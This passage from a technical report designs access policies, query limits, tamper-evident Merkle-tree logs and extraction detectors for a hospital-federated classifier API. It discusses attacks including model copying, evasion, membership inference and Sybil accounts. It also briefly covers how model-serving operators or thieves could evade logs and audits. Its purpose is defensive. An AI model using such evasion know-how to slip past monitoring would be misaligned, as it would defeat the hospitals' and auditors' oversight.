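| Enrolment | FL-Net's team vets every account by hand | A project administrator makes the kits or approves participants online | The operator registers each client's public key, if it has turned this on |
| Connection | Mutual TLS, plus a new key for each training run | Mutual TLS by default, plus a token and signature in every message | TLS, plus a signed timestamp |
| Roles | Researcher, site owner, auditor, platform administrator | Project and organisation administrators, and users with roles such as "lead" | No approval of data use by individual sites, according to Süwer and colleagues |
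| Unknown client | Refused | Refused | Accepted by default |
| End of access | Run keys work only for their own run | Certificates expire after 360 days | Removal is permanent |

By default, Flower clients sign their requests, which prevents one client from impersonating another, but any new client can join with its own key. Flower limits connections to registered keys only if the operator starts the server with a particular option.

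Examples can be even less secure. A tutorial from SCC DigitalHub, a platform that can run Flower, starts the server without a certificate and leaves client authentication off. The tutorial explains how to change both settings, but someone who copies its commands into a real system may leave them as they are. OpenFL, another framework, has an option to turn off TLS for connections that the user trusts.

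Some of FL-Net's endpoints require no login. Anyone can read descriptions of the hospitals' data formats, which makes it easier to create new ones, and inspect the tools that run on hospitals' data. This seems reasonable for a research network that wants outsiders to review its code. FL-Net's relay, which passes messages between hospitals, also has management endpoints that require no login. They aren't reachable from the internet, but an attacker who took over another service on the same internal network could call them. The hospitals' operator should keep a list of every endpoint that requires no login, with a reason for each.

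Süwer and colleagues compared FL-Net with 14 other frameworks and concluded that only FL-Net met all five of their requirements. They wrote the requirements themselves, so the comparison isn't independent. For secure and auditable access, they gave FLARE full marks and Flower partial marks, partly because Flower offers audit logs only in its enterprise version.

A system can have good access control and still give clients its model. NVIDIA's *Client API Usage* shows that FLARE's Client API, despite its name, delivers the global model to every client in each round. FL-Net also sends the model to participating hospitals during training. If all the hospitals agree, it can then offer the finished model as a tool that other users run on the central platform with their own data. That tool is close to a model API, although the hospitals keep their copies of the model.

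Both frameworks let each hospital decide who may use its data. In FLARE, each organisation sets its own rules for the jobs that may run on its machines. The operator of a model API also needs rules that protect the model from the hospitals.

### One party behind many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many accounts or clients that appear independent. NVIDIA lists preventing such attacks as one purpose of authentication. But a certificate helps only if somebody has checked who controls it, because an attacker with 100 valid certificates can authenticate as 100 different clients.

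Query limits must apply to each organisation as well as each account. If a hospital's IT department could freely open accounts that each allow 400 queries a day, 100 accounts would let the hospital send 40,000, as many as the whole federation should have. If the operator also limits the hospital to 2,000 queries a day, it can't exceed that total however many accounts it opens.

Contributions need the same rule. If one hospital could submit a contribution from each of its five accounts every round, while the other 19 hospitals submitted one each, it would supply five of the 24 contributions, or 21%. That is slightly more than the share that made data poisoning work well in the tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

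Fake clients can also expose an honest client's update. By default, FL-Net allows training to start once three sites have agreed. If one attacker controls two of them, it can subtract its own updates from the combined result and work out the third site's update. Vetting accounts by hand is the main protection against this.

Another approach is to attach the limit to whatever needs protecting. In FL-Net, a hospital can set a minimum waiting time between searches of a patient group, no matter who is searching. Users can't get around this limit by opening more accounts, but one researcher who searches often can keep everyone else waiting.

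The opposite problem is many people sharing one account. If a hospital has 30 doctors who read scans and only five accounts, they will share passwords. The operator then can't tell who sent a query, and the hospital can't remove one doctor's access without changing the password for everyone else. The five accounts should belong to departments, and each doctor should log in as themselves through the hospital's existing staff system. Each request then includes a code for the doctor and counts towards the department's 400 queries. FLARE can connect to a site's own login system in a similar way.

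Limits on each organisation don't stop organisations from colluding, but a yearly budget close to real use reduces what they gain. Suppose a hospital reads 600 scans a day, or 219,000 a year. The daily limit would let it send 730,000 queries a year, leaving 511,000 for other purposes. A yearly budget of 275,000 would leave 56,000. Five colluding hospitals would then have a combined 280,000 spare queries a year instead of about 2.6 million.

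The hospitals could still pool the answers from their routine work, more than a million a year, and train a copy of the model on them. No access rule can prevent this, because they would exchange the answers outside the API. A hospital could also let an outside company send queries through its account, much as resellers did with access to commercial language models. The contract should forbid both pooling answers to train a copy and sharing accounts with outside companies.

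### An access policy for the hospitals

In this policy, clinicians and trainers work for a hospital, administrators work for the operator, and auditors are independent of both.

| Action | Clinician | Trainer | Auditor | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Yes, within the limits | Only as part of training | Yes, on a test copy with its own budget | No |
| Submit a contribution | No | Yes, one per hospital per round | No | No |
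| Read metrics | Published results for each version | Published results, and details for their own hospital | All | Load, errors and usage |
| Choose a version | No | No | Approves or rejects it | Switches to it after approval |
| Export weights | No | No | No, but may run tests on them at the operator's site | Only for the sealed backup, with a second person |

Administrators can't request predictions because they create the accounts. Someone who could do both might create an account for a fictitious doctor and use it. Administrators could still break the rule by giving themselves another role, so a second person should approve every role change.

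The policy has to cover every endpoint, including those that people rarely think of as sensitive. The draft API from the W3C Federated Learning Community Group, for example, calls for endpoints that start, pause and terminate training. For the hospitals, only an administrator should have access to these endpoints.

Exact metrics can expose a patient. FL-Net returns zero when a search finds fewer than 100 patients at a hospital, and otherwise rounds the count up to two significant digits. In one of its tests, a hospital had 401 female patients, which FL-Net reported as 410. Suppose exactly one of them was 93 years old. A search for female patients that excluded 93-year-olds would find 400, which is already round, so FL-Net would report it unchanged. The drop from 410 to 400 would reveal that a 93-year-old woman was in the data.

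This works only when the count is just above a round number, but an attacker can add search conditions until the count meets that requirement. The waiting time between searches makes that slow. Süwer and colleagues preferred rounding over random noise because noise either fails against repeated searches or needs complicated methods to keep the answers to similar searches consistent.

The classifier's accuracy figures can have the same problem. If a hospital's test set includes three patients with a rare disease, an accuracy of 67% for those three means the model got exactly one of them wrong. The operator should publish accuracy only for groups of at least 100 patients, and only once for each version.

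### Setting the limits

The settings below are starting points for a hospital that reads 600 scans a day. The operator should adjust them after the tests for evasion, leaks and copying.

| Limit | Setting | Attacks it slows | Honest use it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output detail | Probabilities to the nearest 5 percentage points | Solving for weights, estimating gradients, membership inference from the loss | Weighing up two similarly likely diagnoses |
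| Rate | 100 an hour and 400 a day per account; 2,000 a day per hospital | Evasion using answers alone; use of a stolen token | Re-reading an archive, live video, a busy emergency department |
| Total budget | 275,000 queries a year per hospital | Copying with extra queries | Research projects, epidemics |
| Expiry | 15 minutes for tokens, 90 days for certificates, a fixed end date for old model versions | Use of stolen or forgotten credentials; comparing versions | Night shifts when renewal fails; hospitals that want to keep a version they have tested |

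Rounding works best against attacks that depend on small changes in the answer. If changing one pixel moves a probability from 0.612 to 0.613, the API returns 0.60 both times. A large change remains visible, such as the rise in probability after an update that included the patient's scan. An attacker can also use rounded answers to train a copy of the model. None of these limits replaces differential privacy in training.

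The yearly budget also makes it much less practical to evade the model using only its answers. If each altered image takes 10,000 queries, 56,000 spare queries are enough for five images a year, while 511,000 would be enough for 51.

The operator can cap in advance the number of images and passes in the separate training allowance, but the cap can't be lower than what honest training requires.

A hospital that runs out of queries during an emergency needs a way to continue. The operator could give a named doctor a button that raises the limit by 100 queries immediately, and ask for an explanation the next day. If a hospital uses the button every week, either its normal limit is too low or someone is misusing the button.

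### Common failures

Many accounts remain open after a doctor leaves or a project ends because nobody removes them. The operator can find them by looking for accounts with no login in the last 90 days and comparing the account list with each hospital's current staff. An account that starts using its full allowance after months of inactivity needs attention the same day.

The weights may also be accessible without the API. In FLARE's standard workflow, the server saves the final model on a disk or storage volume, and anyone who can read that volume can copy the model. FL-Net's backup script for hospitals puts all stored data and secrets, including database passwords, into one folder. If the operator of a model API made backups this way, one stolen folder could contain both the model and the passwords.

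Network traffic can also expose the weights. FL-Net encrypts each hospital's update so that only the recipient can read it, but for speed it sends the combined model back to the hospitals under TLS alone. This traffic passes through a relay, so whoever runs the relay could read the model. The operator should list every person and program that can read the weights in storage, in backups and on the network, and revoke access for any that don't need it.

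Developers often add endpoints for debugging, such as one that returns the output of a middle layer, and forget to remove them before launch. A tester can find them by sending requests without a token to every address the service responds to, from both outside and inside the operator's network. The server should refuse each request unless the endpoint is on the list of open endpoints.

Detailed error messages help attackers as well as developers. A message such as "expected input of size 64 × 112 × 112" reveals where the operator has cut the network, and a file path may reveal where the weights are stored. If the service responds differently to an unknown account and a wrong password, anyone can find out which accounts exist. The tester should send damaged images, images of the wrong size and expired tokens, and check what the replies reveal. Users need only a short error code, and the details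 can stay in the operator's log. FL-Net similarly keeps a hospital's local logs from the central platform when a tool fails.

Budgets can also reset by accident. If the server counts queries by key, a hospital that renews its certificate every 90 days gets a new yearly budget each time. Its four budgets would add up to 1.1 million queries, more than the daily limit allows in a year, so the yearly budget would never take effect. The same could happen when a client returns to a Flower federation with a new key pair. A reset has occurred if a hospital's total exceeds its budget although none of its keys has gone over the limit. To test for this, the operator can use part of a budget, renew the key and check that the remaining budget hasn't changed. It should also send queries through every machine that runs the service, because if four machines keep separate counts, an account can send 1,600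 queries a day.

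## Keeping logs, detecting misuse and auditing the operator

The server can enforce access limits with a few counters, but the hospitals need a lasting record of every request to investigate suspected misuse months later or to check that the operator kept its promises.

An operator could start from the audit log in AI4EOSC, a European platform on which scientists train and run machine-learning models. Everything a user does there goes through a single API, which keeps a central log even though the computers behind it are in five countries (Heredia, López García and colleagues, *AI4EOSC*, 2025). The paper lists job submissions, changes to running deployments, the creation and revocation of secrets such as client tokens, and use of the model catalogue as logged events, but not prediction requests. An operator who logged only the listed events would know who had deployed the classifier but not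 who had then sent it 40,000 images.

The hospitals' operator should send predictions, training contributions, version changes and administrators' actions through one gateway that records each one before passing it on.

### What each record contains

| Field | Example | Question | Lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 14:32:07 UTC | When did this happen, and after what? | Bursts of queries, and the order of events across accounts |
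| Organisation | Hospital 7 | Whose budget does it count towards? | The total across a hospital's accounts |
| Account | Radiology, doctor code 41 | Who sent it? | Whether one stolen login or a whole department was responsible |
| Action | Predict | What did they ask for? | The difference between a diagnosis, a training step and an attempt to export the weights |
| Model version | Hash of version 12 | Which model answered? | Which patients a faulty version affected |
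| Input | Keyed hash of the image | Has anyone sent this image before? | Repeated queries, and proof of which image led to a disputed answer |
| Output | Probabilities to the nearest 5 points, and a keyed hash of the answer | How much did the client learn? | How much a copier collected, and whether someone later changed the answer |
| Budget left | 212 of 400 today | Did the limits work? | Accidental resets and separate counts on different machines |
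| Decision | Refused, hourly limit | What did the server do, and why? | Failed attempts, which may be the first sign of an attack |

For a training contribution, the record also needs the round, the hospital's weight in the average and a hash of what it sent.

If the log stored an ordinary hash of each image, anyone with the log and a patient's scan could check whether the hospital had sent that scan. A keyed hash prevents this, because nobody can compute it without a secret key. Identical images still get the same value under the same key, so the operator can notice an account that sends one scan 100 times to average out noise, or sends it before and after an update. But changing a single pixel gives a completely different value, so the hashes don't reveal an attacker who sends thousands of slightly altered copies of a scan.

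To find those, someone has to compare the images themselves. The operator could easily store them, since 20 hospitals each reading 600 scans a day would produce about 1.8 GB a day at one byte per value, but it would then build up an archive of patients' images. It would be better for each hospital to keep the exact images it sent and for the operator to keep only the hashes. An auditor with the key can then ask for the image behind a record and check that it matches. The contract should treat a missing image as a failed check, since a dishonest hospital might claim to have lost it.

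Süwer and colleagues describe how each hospital in the FL-Net research network also keeps sensitive logs on its own machines, recording searches of its patient data and which patients matched.

### Making later changes visible

An operator in a dispute has a reason to edit its own log. Cloud companies offer logs with built-in integrity checks, but these depend on trusting whoever runs the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that this trust fails when the company running the log is a party to the dispute.

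The simplest protection is a hash chain. Each record $r_i$ gets a hash that also covers the previous one:

$$c_i = H(r_i, c_{i-1}).$$

In a hash-chained log, changing one record changes its hash and every hash after it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype of such a log, with a program that replays the chain and reports the first record whose hash doesn't match. However, an operator who alters record 500 can recompute its hash and all the later ones. The chain exposes this only if someone else has kept one of the original hashes from record 500 or later.

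Older schemes also changed the secret key after each entry, so that an intruder could not forge records made before the break-in. According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), these schemes need careful key management, and an auditor still has to check the entries in sequence.

A Merkle tree makes it much quicker to check a single record. As IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) defines it, this is a binary tree in which each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. With four records, the operator computes

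$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

Suppose the hashes of the four records are 17, 42, 58 and 91, and a toy function combines two numbers *a* and *b* by keeping the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*. The first pair gives 345, so $h_{12}$ is 45. The second gives 811, so $h_{34}$ is 11. Combining 45 and 11 gives 212, so the root is 12.

The operator signs the root and sends it to every hospital. The hospital that sent the third request can compute 58 from its own copy of the record. To check that the record is in the log, it needs only two more numbers from the operator, 91 and 45. It combines 58 with 91 to get 11, then 45 with 11 to get 12, which matches the root.

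If the operator later changed the second record so that its hash became 43, $h_{12}$ would become 52 and the root would become 33. The hospitals already have the signed root, 12, so they can prove that the log changed. The toy function has only 100 possible results, which makes forgery easy, but a real 256-bit hash has far too many to search. For a day with 40,000 records, the proof for one record contains 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

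The root reveals almost nothing about the records, so the operator can publish it and keep the log private. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) proposes storing the root on a public blockchain. For 20 named hospitals, sending it to all of them every hour should be enough. The hospitals need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show them different logs. Laurie notes in a draft of the IETF standard that comparing roots exposes this efficiently.

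The operator must also prove that each new version of the log contains everything in the old one. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a tree that supports both this proof and the proof that a single record is present. Their system handled more than 1,750 events a second. At that rate, logging the records for the 12,000 scans that the 20 hospitals read in a day would take about 7 seconds.

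To protect against missing records, the server should return a signed receipt with each answer, committing the operator to include the record in the next hourly root. If the record isn't there, the receipt and the root together are evidence against the operator. The IETF standard for certificate logs has a similar rule. Google describes a sensible division of labour, in which clients check individual entries and a few dedicated auditors download the whole log.

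### What a log cannot prove

A Merkle tree can show that nobody altered a record after the operator published the root, but not that the operator recorded every event or recorded it truthfully. Crosby and Wallach don't assume that the log's operator is honest, but the proofs they demand from the operator concern events already in the log.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), on detecting the theft of a model from a data centre, has to assume that the log is complete and correct. Otherwise a thief could send data through an unlogged channel or log a harmless answer in place of the real one. The hospitals have the same problem. If an administrator copies the weights from a disk or classifies a friend's images without using the gateway, the log has no record of it, and no hospital has a receipt to show that one is missing.

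An auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the log, such as the cloud company's bills for computing time, its records of who read the disk that holds the weights, and the amount of data that left the network. If the machines did enough work to process 15,000 images on a day with only 12,000 log entries, the operator has to explain the difference.

An enclave can narrow the gap by withholding each answer until it has signed a record of that answer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an outsider can use such a record to confirm that the hardware's signature is genuine, that the approved model was running, that nobody changed the answer afterwards, that the input matches the original file, and that the record predates the dispute.

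### Detecting a copier from its queries

Most research on detecting misuse concerns model extraction, because copying a model takes many queries. *PRADA* (2018) introduced an influential early test. An honest user's images vary naturally, whereas an attacker often makes new images at chosen distances from earlier ones. For each image $x_i$, PRADA finds the distance to the closest earlier image from the same client that got the same label from the model *F*:

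$$d_i = \min_{j<i,\ F(x_j)=F(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert.$$

To save time, the detector compares the new image with only some of the earlier ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it tests how closely they follow a normal distribution and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

On handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, it had trouble with legitimate sequences of photographs taken while approaching the same sign. Several scans of one patient could cause similar false alarms. PRADA also examines each client separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid it. *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that FDINet, a newer method for finding colluding clients, also needs enough queries from each identity before it can detect anything.

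PRADA did much worse in later tests. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, set several detectors for image classifiers to accept 95% of honest queries. When the honest queries resembled the training data, PRADA missed 18% to 96% of the malicious ones. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that on text the original PRADA test flagged 51.6% of honest users and only 49.0% of attackers.

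Mei and colleagues' detector keeps features of the last few queries from each account, 16 or 32 in the main tests. It groups them by predicted label and compares their average and spread with those of the training images. When set to accept 95% of honest queries, it missed at most 4.8% of the malicious ones. At that setting, a hospital that reads 600 scans a day would have 30 honest queries rejected daily. D-ADD answers suspicious queries with a random label. A medical operator would have to drop that step and use the detector only to raise an alarm.

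The method also assumes that attackers have little data like the training set. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough of it could train a comparable model without stealing one. A hospital falls in between, since it has some of the training data but may still want the benefit of the other nineteen hospitals' data. If it tried to steal the model, its queries would look normal to this detector, and those of an honest children's hospital might look more suspicious.

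*Model-Guardian* (2025) reports over 97% detection and under 2% false alarms on CIFAR-10, but only against attackers who generate synthetic images because they have no real ones. A hospital trying to copy the model would have real images, so these figures do not cover that case.

Other recent methods test queries in batches. Liu and colleagues take 1,500 queries at a time, turn each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how much the batch differs from past honest traffic. In their tests with language models, the method flagged 0.3% of honest batches. It flagged every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, but only 59.0% of batches in which the attacker's share was 5%.

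The operator should examine each hospital's queries separately. If one account sends 400 queries a day to copy the model, on top of the hospital's usual 600, they make up 40% of the hospital's traffic but only about 3% of the federation's. A batch of 1,500 queries would cover a day and a half of that hospital's traffic. Separating the traffic helps only if the extra queries differ from ordinary scans, and nobody has shown that the detection method works on medical images.

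These detectors also need reference data that contains only honest queries. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5% attack queries into the reference data, false alarms on honest batches rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. If a hospital had been copying the model since launch, the operator could mistake its queries for normal use and include them in the reference data.

Khilar (2026) gives the bulk approach a harder test in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, using a million real messages to a chatbot. Liu and colleagues' method raised false alarms in 11.6% of test cases, against a target of 1%. The 11.6% rate is probably a better guide to daily use than 0.3%, because real traffic changes from week to week.

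Khilar's own detector looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But the attackers in these tests controlled a large share of the accounts. When they controlled 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The method also can't distinguish copying from some honest work. In the development tests, groups of users running a standard set of mathematics questions triggered it in about 80% of weeks. Hospitals that test a new model version on the same set of scans could also trigger it, so they should announce such tests in advance.

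One of Khilar's proofs explains why better statistics can't solve this problem. Suppose honest users behave exactly like a copying campaign in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, and the operator tolerates false alarms in a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks. No test based on the queries can then detect the campaign in more than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

of the weeks when it is active. If hospitals run a joint project that looks like copying in 10% of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in 1%, it can detect at most 10% of real campaigns. A hospital that trains a copy only on answers about its own patients sends no unusual queries at all.

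For the hospitals, comparing queries with patients will probably work better than comparing queries with one another. Every clinical query should correspond to a scan in the hospital's register. If a hospital sent 1,000 queries on a day when it scanned 600 patients, the auditor can ask about the 400 extra queries. Some will have harmless explanations, such as retries after a network failure.

### How many alarms are real

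A detector with good accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the operator checks 100 accounts on each of 250 working days, which makes 25,000 account-days. One account attacks on 50 of them. The detector catches 80% of attack days and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 50}{0.8 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 24{,}950} \approx \frac{40}{290} \approx 14\%.$$

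The operator gets about 40 true alarms and 250 false ones a year, or a little more than one alarm per working day. One analyst could handle that, but may stop checking them carefully because about six out of every seven are false.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, about 62% would be real. In Khilar's tests, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a 12% rate in later weeks because the operator's reference data had gone out of date. At 12%, the hospitals would get about 3,000 false alarms a year, and only 1.3% of alarms would be real. The operator should recalculate the threshold regularly, using whole weeks of past traffic that it has reason to trust.

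Requiring two alarms for the same account within a five-day week also helps. If false alarms were independent from day to day, there would be about 5 false weekly alarms a year, and the operator would detect nearly all of the 10 weeks with an attack. In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because a doctor with an unusual research project may trigger the detector every day until the project ends. The operator should record the reason for each false alarm and use it to adjust the rules.

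### Protecting the log itself

The log is sensitive even without images, because it shows when a clinic was busy, how quickly each doctor works and, to anyone who can match times with appointments, which patients had a scan. Each hospital should see only its own records and keep the list that links codes to doctors. Administrators need usage totals and errors, while the independent auditor may see all the records. The gateway should also log every search of the log.

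The operator could keep full records for 13 months, long enough to check a yearly budget, and then delete them. Deletion doesn't break the Merkle tree if the operator keeps the records' hashes. Each record should contain a random number, so that nobody can use its hash to confirm a guess about the deleted record's contents. The operator should destroy the key for the image hashes on the same schedule, after the auditor has finished with it.

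Encrypting the images or splitting them between servers reduces this problem but removes the evidence that content-based detectors need. The operator also can't compute a hash of the original image, and a dishonest hospital could supply a false one.

As a compromise, an attested program in an enclave can decrypt the image, compute the keyed hash and run the detector, then give the operator only the hash and a score. The hospitals have to inspect this program too, because a detailed enough score could reveal something about the image. If the hospitals instead choose encryption that only they can undo, the operator has to rely on query limits and on audits at the hospitals.

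### Legal duties in the European Union

Three EU laws affect the logs of a medical classifier, and they don't all apply yet.

| Law and setting | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, all personal data | Keep data no longer than necessary and protect it; report most breaches within 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses such as emergency triage | Record events automatically; keep logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
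| AI Act, AI in medical devices that need outside approval | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| European Health Data Space, reuse of health records for research | Keep access logs of the secure processing environment for at least a year | 26 March 2029 |
| European Health Data Space, scans used in patients' care | Let patients see who accessed their data, for at least three years after each access | 26 March 2031 |

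*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the AI Act's high-risk duties to the two dates in the table. The later date will usually apply to a diagnostic classifier, because it is a medical device. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to change how the Act applies to medical devices, so the operator should check the rules again before launch.

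The Act requires logs mainly to trace risks and malfunctions, and it doesn't require the operator to store every image. The system's provider, probably the operator, and the hospitals that use the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The GDPR already applies and sets no fixed period for logs, so the operator has to justify the 13 months. It still covers a record whose patient name or image has been replaced with a keyed hash if the operator can link the record to the patient. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can find out when and why someone consulted their data, but not normally which employee did so. Each hospital should therefore be able to find the log records for a given patient.

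The European Health Data Space Regulation has been in force since March 2025, but its main duties start later. Its rule on patients' access concerns the hospitals' record systems more than the classifier. Its rule on research matters if the federation trains on records obtained through the new permit system. National law may also set longer retention periods for hospitals.

### An audit plan

The hospitals should choose and pay the auditor together, and the operator should have no power to dismiss it.

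| Check | Who | Evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are our requests in the log? | Each hospital, automatically | Receipts and signed roots | Every hour |
| Do all hospitals see the same, consistent log? | Auditor | Roots from all 20 hospitals, full log | Every month |
| Did administrators follow the rules? | Auditor and a hospital representative | Role changes, version switches, exports of weights | Every month |
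| Does the approved model answer? | Auditor, through hospitals' accounts | Answers to 300 test scans, published hash, access to the weights at the operator's site | Every three months |
| Did anyone use the model outside the gateway? | Auditor | Cloud bills, disk access, network traffic | Every three months |
| Do queries correspond to patients? | Auditor | 100 records per hospital, matching images, scan register | Every six months |
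| Do the detectors work? | Independent tester | A planned attack and the resulting alarms | Every year, and after major changes |

The check on the approved model follows an idea in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing companies that run language models. The auditor sends ordinary-looking queries and identifies itself only after receiving the answers, so the company can't give it special treatment. The company then has to prove that the answers came from the model it committed to. The hospitals' auditor can instead rerun the test scans on the committed weights and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. If the operator used another model for a random 1% of queries, an auditor sending 300 test scans would have a 95% chance of catching it.

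If 3% of a hospital's queries did not relate to a patient, a sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those queries. The auditor should choose the records after the operator has published the roots, so that nobody can prepare the chosen records in advance.

When a detector raises an alarm about a hospital, an analyst should check the same day for an announced test or a known research project, then call the hospital's contact. Doctors must continue to get correct answers in the meantime. The operator can reduce the account's limit to its usual clinical volume and suspend deletion of the relevant records. If the hospital has no explanation after two working days, the auditor compares the queries with the images and the scan register. If the auditor confirms misuse, the operator revokes the accounts responsible and the hospitals apply the contract's penalties. If the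 attacker altered scans to change the diagnoses, a doctor has to read the originals again.

Alarms about the operator need a different procedure, because the operator can't investigate itself. A hospital that finds a missing record, or a root that differs from another hospital's, should send the signed evidence to the auditor and the other nineteen hospitals. The operator gets one day to explain. A committee of the hospitals then decides whether to continue, to stop sending images, or to open the sealed backup of the weights and run the model themselves.
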